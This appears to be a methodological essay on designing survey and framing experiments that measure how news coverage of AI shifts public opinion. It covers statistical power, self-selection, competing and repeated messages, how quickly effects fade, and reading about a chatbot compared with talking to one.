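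Regular surveys can supply the missing figure for the period before an event. Jones (2024), in *Support for AI Development*, has surveyed 11 randomly selected Americans from Prolific every day since April 2024, at a cost of about three dollars a day in payments to respondents. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had said how far they agreed with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". On a scale from −3 to 3, average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the last 30. (The published margins of error of about ±0.05 look too small. Other results in the paper imply a standard deviation of about 1.65, which gives ±0.18 for 330 people, but the fall is still well beyond chance.)

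Support seems to have risen until about 18 April 2025 and fallen afterwards. The standard error of that date is 19 days, so the turning point could be more than a month earlier or later, and that period contains too many AI stories to link the turn to any one of them.

Jones recruits a new random group from the same pool each day, which makes the groups before and after an event more comparable than they would be in an ordinary survey interrupted by an event. In that kind of survey, people who answer on the first day may be keener or less busy than those who answer a week later, so a difference between early and late answers may not come from the event.

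The main limitation is the number of people. By the earlier formula for statistical power, comparing the 30 days before an event with the 30 days after it would reliably detect a change of

2.80 × √(2/330) ≈ 0.22 standard deviations

in average opinion. If only 30% of the public encountered the story, the effect on those people would have to be about 0.22 / 0.3 = 0.73 standard deviations, far more than most vignettes achieve. The general downward trend would also lower support by about 0.08 points between the two months, so a researcher would have to subtract it first.

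### A feasible benchmark study

A better test for AI news could follow the American design with a larger sample. It would need an event with a known date, such as a scheduled government report on AI or a new law taking effect.

1. A few weeks before the event, the researchers ask a large panel about AI, their main news sources and how familiar they are with the subject. Familiarity is worth measuring because, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, estimates of the risk changed less among people who already knew more about it (a correlation of −0.38).
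2. Shortly before the event, a random group reads a mock news report about it, and everyone in the panel answers the main questions. Nobody yet knows how journalists will present the event, so the researchers prepare several versions, as Barabas and Jerit did for one of their surveys.
3. After the event, they collect the real coverage and record which outlets reported the main facts and how they framed them.
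4. A week later, they ask the control group the same questions again and compare changes in opinion between people whose news sources covered the event and people whose sources did not.

Such a study is within reach of existing research budgets. Suppose that the mock report has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations and the real coverage an effect of 0.1 on the people it reaches. Let e be the share of the control group that the coverage reaches, N the size of that group and ρ the correlation between a person's answers at different times. In units of the standard deviation, the variance of the estimated effect of real coverage is

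2(1 − ρ) / [e(1 − e)N]

With e = 0.3 and ρ = 0.7, about 1,000 readers of the mock report and 4,500 people in the control group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two effects. The total, 5,500, is about half the number of people in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments. A real study would need somewhat more people, because some drop out between surveys and others misreport what they read.

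The comparison in the fourth step is weakened because people choose their own news, and those who follow technology coverage might have changed their opinions anyway. An additional survey before the event would show whether the two groups' opinions were already diverging. The researchers could also send links to real articles to a random part of the control group, who could ignore them. The proportion who open a link directly measures exposure, and random assignment makes it fair to compare those who were sent links with those who weren't.

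The researchers can't know in advance when an accident such as the unauthorised access in the British poll will happen. They could still survey a panel regularly and test vignettes about several plausible kinds of accident, then return to the control group when something similar happens. The vignette would match the real story less closely, and they might wait a long time for a suitable accident.

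To observe behaviour as well as opinion, researchers could give each participant a personal link to a real petition and, with permission, record who signs. But signing is rare, so detecting a rise in the signing rate from 3% to 4% would take about 5,300 people in each group.

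## Choice of news, competing messages, fading effects and prior exposure

In most framing experiments, people read an article they didn't choose, see one side of the argument and answer questions within minutes. Outside experiments, people choose their own stories, come across opposing ones, forget much of what they read and have often heard the argument before. Any of these differences could help explain why real coverage had weaker effects than survey texts in Barabas and Jerit's study.

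### Letting some people choose

People who would never click on a story about AI still have to read it in a survey. If they react differently from people who would have clicked, the average effect differs from the effect on either group.

Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*, proposed keeping the usual randomly assigned texts but letting an additional random group choose what to read. Suppose the texts are a hostile article about AI and a recipe, and 30% of people would pick the article. These people already worry about AI and rate their concern at 5.0 out of 7 whatever they read. The other 70% answer 4.0 after the recipe and 4.5 after the article. (The figures are invented.) The group averages are then

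- assigned the article: 0.3 × 5.0 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 4.65
- assigned the recipe: 0.3 × 5.0 + 0.7 × 4.0 = 4.30
- free to choose: 0.3 × 5.0 + 0.7 × 4.0 = 4.30

An ordinary experiment has only the two assigned groups and would report that the article raises concern by 0.35 points. The free-choice group lets the researcher divide this up. It differs from the recipe group only in what the article's natural readers read, and from the article group only in what everyone else read:

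- effect on people who would pick the article = (4.30 − 4.30) / 0.3 = 0
- effect on people who would not = (4.65 − 4.30) / 0.7 = 0.5

This article would change people's opinions only where they can't easily avoid it, such as on a television in a waiting room, and not on a website where they choose what to open.

The calculation assumes that an article has the same effect whether a person chose it or a computer assigned it. That may be wrong, since people probably read a story more carefully when they chose it themselves.

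The method also needs many respondents. Dividing by the share of people who would pick the article also divides its precision, so the earlier sample-size formula becomes

n ≈ 15.7 / (share² × d²) per group

For an effect of d = 0.2 on the 30% who would pick the article, this gives about 4,400 people per group instead of 392. In the sample output in CRAN's *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, a guide to software for this method, for example, the estimated effect on Republicans' ratings of Barack Obama is −9.5 for those who would choose the treatment and −3.4 for those who would not. The standard errors, 13.1 and 7.1, are too large to show whether the effect differs between the two.

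### More than two options

If people can choose between an AI article, a sports report and a recipe, the subtraction no longer works. The difference between the free-choice group and the recipe group now combines two effects, that of the AI article on people who prefer AI news and that of the sports report on people who prefer sport, and this single difference is not enough to separate them.

Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2014), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, deal with this by first asking all respondents what they would choose. After some unrelated questions, a random half receive an assigned item and the rest choose one. The researchers tried this in June 2014 with 3,023 Americans, using short clips from *The Rachel Maddow Show* on the liberal channel MSNBC, *The O'Reilly Factor* on the conservative channel Fox News, and two entertainment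 programmes. Respondents then rated their clip on an index from 0 to 1.

Among people assigned a clip, those who watched the opposing side's programme gave lower ratings than those who watched entertainment. The gap was 0.26 among people who had said they would choose their own side's programme, 0.17 among those who had said entertainment, and 0.09 among those who had said they would choose the opposing side's.

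These comparisons rely on what people said they would choose. In the free-choice half, 91% of those who had named entertainment picked it, but only 78% of those who had named the opposing side's programme picked that. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated the lowest and highest effects consistent with the data, without assuming anything about how people who switch would respond. For people who would actually choose the opposing side's programme, this range is centred on zero, so the gap of 0.09 may not apply to them.

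The design also works with written news. In *Persuading the Enemy*, De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019) used it in a study of 7,298 Americans, with edited online articles about legalising marijuana. The Fox News and MSNBC versions were nearly identical except that one opposed legalisation and the other supported it. The third option was a Food Network article about food shopping. The scale for opinions on marijuana policy ran from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and responses had a standard deviation of about 0.22.

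Reading the Fox article instead of the MSNBC one moved opinion in the conservative direction by 0.04 among people who said they preferred entertainment, by 0.035 among those who preferred Fox and by 0.018 among those who preferred MSNBC. Only the effect in the MSNBC group was not statistically significant. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues conclude that partisan news is most likely to persuade people who would rather read something else. But judging from the published confidence intervals, the difference between 0.04 and 0.018 is only a little over one standard error, so the three groups may well have responded equally.

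Even the estimated effect on people who prefer entertainment depends on how well their stated preferences predict their choices. If those who say they prefer it and those who actually choose it would differ in average opinion by 0.02 after reading the same article, the true effect on the second group could be zero. Once sampling error is included, a difference of 0.01 is enough to make zero plausible. The experiment is reasonable evidence that political news can sway people who would normally skip it, but weak evidence that it sways them more than its usual audience.

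Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, treats the inclination to choose a message as a matter of degree and proposes a design for estimating how the message's effect varies with that inclination. None of the AI news experiments described so far let readers choose what to read, so their results apply most directly to news that people come across without looking for it.

### Opposing messages

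Someone who reads a hostile article about AI on Monday may read a favourable one on Tuesday. If the two are equally persuasive and their effects are additive, her opinion of AI ends up unchanged.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing frames in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), using experiments about urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed the framing effects but did not eliminate them. A frame's quality mattered more than how often people encountered it, so repeating a weak argument doesn't necessarily offset a strong one.

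The 2024 mock-article experiment shows why opposing articles need not cancel each other out. Its favourable article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points, and its hostile article lowered it by 0.67. If these effects are additive, people who read both would average 0.43 points below the control group. No group read both, so this is only a prediction.

Battiston and colleagues included a balanced text in their three-country experiment. Their pessimistic statement raised demand for political intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and their optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. If the two halves of the balanced statement had equal influence, it should have raised demand by about 2.1 points, midway between these effects. It raised demand by 4.0 points. The pessimistic half may have had more influence, but the gap of 1.9 points is less than two standard errors.

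In *Real, but Limited*, a meta-analysis, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined the results of 138 experiments on framing in politics generally. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small in the more realistic studies with competing frames. By convention, d = 0.5 is a medium effect and d = 0.2 is a small one.

One-sided experiments on AI news therefore probably overstate the influence of a frame that has active opponents. The size of the overstatement is less certain, because studies with competing frames may also differ from one-sided studies in their topics, texts or samples. Most AI experiments also measure only opinions and plans, and the negligible effects found on behaviour suggest that changes in these may not alter what people do.

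To measure competition directly, a researcher can use four groups that read neither article, only the favourable one, only the hostile one, or both in random order. If the effects add up, then

effect of both = effect of favourable article + effect of hostile article

A departure from this rule is an interaction, so it is hard to detect. A researcher who only wants to know the net effect of two-sided coverage on opinion can compare the "both" group with the "neither" group, which requires far fewer participants.

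### How long an effect lasts

Competing messages rarely arrive together, so their effect also depends on how quickly people forget. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman varied the order and timing of opposing messages in two experiments. Messages received at the same time neutralised each other. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest message because the influence of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about the information had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had read earlier.

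Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese found slower fading in *Getting Real* (2011). They showed 625 people one of two versions of a news frame and randomly assigned each person to be tested immediately, after a day, after a week or after two weeks. The effects were "surprisingly persistent", most of all among people with moderate political knowledge. However, if the groups were equal, only about 78 people would have read each version at each point in time. The standard error of d would then be about 0.16, which is too large to tell whether an effect had fallen from 0.4 to 0.2 or had not fallen at all.

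No experiment on AI news seems to have measured opinion again days or weeks later. Silva Luna and colleagues asked their questions immediately after people had read an article or used a chatbot, and they say it is still an open question how long the effects last. The effect sizes reported for AI news therefore apply only to the first few minutes after exposure.

One reason for the gap may be the cost of recruiting enough participants. Suppose an article has an effect of d = 0.30 and loses half of it each week, leaving 0.075 after two weeks. By a standard power calculation, a study needs about 174 people per group to detect the immediate effect and about 2,800 to detect what remains. If 30% of people don't return for the second survey, the researcher has to start with about 4,000 per group.

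If participants answer the same questions immediately and again two weeks later, some will remember their first answers and repeat them, which makes the effect look more durable than it is. Randomly assigning people to different delays, as Lecheler and de Vreese did, avoids this if each person answers only once. The researcher should also check whether one article made its readers less likely to return, because that would bias the comparison in the same way as dropping people who fail an attention check.

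### When one reading is too few

Fading effects suggest that surveys exaggerate the influence of news, but repeated exposure could mean that they understate it. Articles that each shift opinion only slightly may together have a large influence if people read similar ones every week.

Suppose each article has an effect d, people read one a week, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives from one week to the next. The effect just after the latest article then approaches

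d + d × r + d × r² + … = d / (1 − r)

If each weekly exposure adds an effect of d = 0.1 and half of the accumulated effect survives each week, the total levels off at 0.2. If 90% survives, the total reaches 1.0, a huge change in opinion. An experiment with a single reading would find 0.1 in both cases. Durability therefore matters even to someone who cares only about the long-term influence of the news.

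The formula probably exaggerates the build-up, because it gives the tenth article the same effect as the first. A reader who already knows that chatbots invent facts gains little from reading it again. Chong and Druckman's finding that quality matters more than frequency also counts against a large build-up. So does the study *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, although covert persuasion by a chatbot differs from reading the news. Still, no experiment has tested weeks of one-sided AI news, so a large build-up remains possible.

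A direct test would randomly assign people to receive one article, one article a week for eight weeks, or none. The weekly articles should make the same general case with different events, as real coverage does. Everyone would answer the questions a week after the final article, so that the effect of the last reading has time to fade.

### People who have heard it before

Repeated coverage can also influence respondents before an experiment begins. If most of them have already read that AI could take their jobs, another article on the subject may not change their answers. The control group's answers already reflect the earlier coverage, so the experiment finds little difference between the groups even if that coverage had a large effect when it first appeared.

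Suppose that a frame shifts opinion by 0.30 standard deviations the first time someone meets it and has no further effect after that. If 70% of respondents met it before the survey, the experiment will measure

(1 − 0.7) × 0.30 = 0.09

Detecting an effect of 0.09 takes about 1,900 people per group. With a smaller sample, researchers would probably conclude that the frame doesn't work, even if the frame had changed most participants' opinions before the study.

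James Druckman and Thomas Leeper call this *pretreatment*. *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (2012) presents one study in which they controlled what people encountered beforehand and another in which the earlier exposure occurred naturally. In both, this exposure could influence the experiment's results. They argue that researchers who ignore pretreatment can misjudge how easily public opinion changes.

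Prior exposure can hide a framing effect only if the earlier effect has lasted. If an article's influence disappears within a week, someone who read a similar article last month should react to a new one much as she did to the first. A researcher therefore can't explain a null result by prior exposure and also assume that framing effects fade quickly, unless she has evidence that constant coverage keeps renewing them.

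An experiment with two rounds can measure fading, repetition and prior exposure together. In the first week, a random half of the sample reads a hostile article about AI. Two weeks later, a random half of each group reads a similar article, and everyone then rates their support for developing AI from 1 to 7. The averages might be as follows (these are invented):

| | No article in week 3 | Hostile article in week 3 |
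|---|---|---|
| No article in week 1 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Hostile article in week 1 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

Among people who are new to it, the article immediately lowers support by 0.4 (4.1 versus 4.5), and after two weeks support is still 0.3 lower (4.2 versus 4.5). Among people who read an article in the first week, the later one lowers support by only 0.1 (4.1 versus 4.2), and people who read both are no more negative than people who read only the recent one. A researcher who recruited only people with prior exposure would therefore report an effect of −0.1 and might dismiss the article as ineffective. With a standard deviation of 1.6, reliably detecting the difference between effects of −0.4 and −0.1 would require about 900 people in each of the four groups.

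A simpler approach is to ask people beforehand what they have read about AI, then compare the effect on those who have and haven't seen the frame. But this relies on people's memory of news they chose themselves. Alternatively, the researcher can use a fact that nobody could have read before, such as a finding about to be published, though readers may still know the general argument it supports.

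### Polls in 2026 and experiments from 2024

Americans in late 2026 have clearly heard the case against AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in September most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. In an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

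Jones's daily survey can show how fast opinion is changing because its question has stayed the same, unlike polls that word their questions differently. Between the spring of 2024 and May 2026, support in the survey fell by 0.53 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.32 standard deviations.

The mock-article experiment took place in May 2024, near the start of this series. Reading the hostile article once lowered average support by 0.67 points. Over the next two years, average support in the series fell by nearly as much, on a scale of the same length. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different questions and panels, but a control group recruited today would very likely start out more negative than the 2024 group. The same applies to the experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, and Battiston and colleagues, ran in 2024.

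Hostile articles may still influence readers even though opinion of AI has already fallen. If it fell because people had read the mock article's arguments elsewhere, the article should now have a smaller effect. If it fell for other reasons, such as people's own experience of AI at work, the arguments could still be new to many readers. Favourable articles might now be more persuasive because they are more surprising, or less persuasive because readers no longer believe them.

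Lack of room on the answer scale is unlikely to be the main problem yet. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would raise the share who say "too fast" from 50% to 58%, or from 64% to 71%. The increase would be noticeably smaller only if agreement started much higher. For example, the same shift would raise a share of 85% to 89%.

Effects measured in 2024 are still evidence that news could change opinions of AI, but researchers shouldn't assume the effects are the same size today. The best check would be to give the 2024 articles and questions to a new sample from the same panel. A random part of that sample could instead read articles about recent events with the same slant, which would show whether a weaker effect comes from outdated articles or from a change in the public.

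### Reading about AI and talking to it

People also learn about AI by using it, and a news frame may influence how they later judge a chatbot. Silva Luna and colleagues ran two experiments in Germany in August 2025 to compare the two settings. In the first, 862 people read an article about a medical chatbot that stressed either progress or risk. The article also described the chatbot in humanlike terms (warm and empathetic), machinelike terms (precise and objective) or neither.

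In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that stressed either progress or risk. They then chatted with a bot about an unrelated subject, brain–computer interfaces, and rated the bot. The bot was either "Kai", with a human picture and a warm manner, or "InfoBot", with a picture of a chip and a factual manner.

Silva Luna and colleagues report that the progress frame raised trust by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale in the article experiment and had no reliable direct effect in the chatbot experiment. They conclude that framing works differently in the two settings. But their statistical model lets the effect of the frame vary with the description of the chatbot, so the 0.43 applies only to the article with neither description. Adding the published interaction terms gives the effect for every version:

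| Setting | Description or design of the chatbot | Effect of progress frame on trust, points |
|---|---|---|
| Article | Neither | 0.43 |
| Article | Humanlike | 0.03 |
| Article | Machinelike | −0.05 |
| Conversation | Humanlike | 0.07 |
| Conversation | Machinelike | 0.11 |

The frame's average effect was about 0.14 points in the article experiment and 0.09 in the conversation experiment, each with a standard error of roughly 0.075. These estimates suggest that the effect was small in both settings and may have been the same.

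The large effect of 0.43 comes from one of the six article versions. Trust was lowest when the article stressed risk and didn't describe the chatbot's manner, and it was 0.28 to 0.48 points higher in the other five. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that either description reassures readers who have just been told about risks, while readers of a favourable article don't need reassurance. Their explanation is plausible, and the interaction for the machinelike description remains significant after correction for multiple tests. However, they had predicted the opposite pattern, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the explanation.

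In the conversation experiment, framing may have worked through fear. People who read the progress article were less afraid, and less fearful people later trusted the chatbot more. The estimated effect through fear is 0.054 points, or about 0.04 standard deviations. The researchers measured fear before the conversation, so trust in the bot can't have caused it. But they did not randomly assign fear, and people who are easily frightened by an article about AI may distrust chatbots for other reasons. In the article experiment, neither fear nor hope explained the effect of the frame.

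People who knew more about AI, used it more and liked it better trusted it more in both experiments, but the frame influenced them about as much as it influenced others. In the article experiment, each additional point on a combined measure of knowledge, use and liking changed the frame's effect on trust by 0.00 points (95% interval −0.15 to 0.14). This suggests that familiarity with AI doesn't make people immune to framing, but the measure doesn't record whether they had seen these particular arguments before.

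Silva Luna and colleagues acknowledge that the two experiments differed in subject, source article and design as well as setting. The frame also appeared only in articles, never in the chatbot's answers. For a cleaner comparison, researchers could randomly assign people to read about the medical study or ask a chatbot about it, keep the facts and slant the same in both, and then ask everyone the same questions about AI in general.
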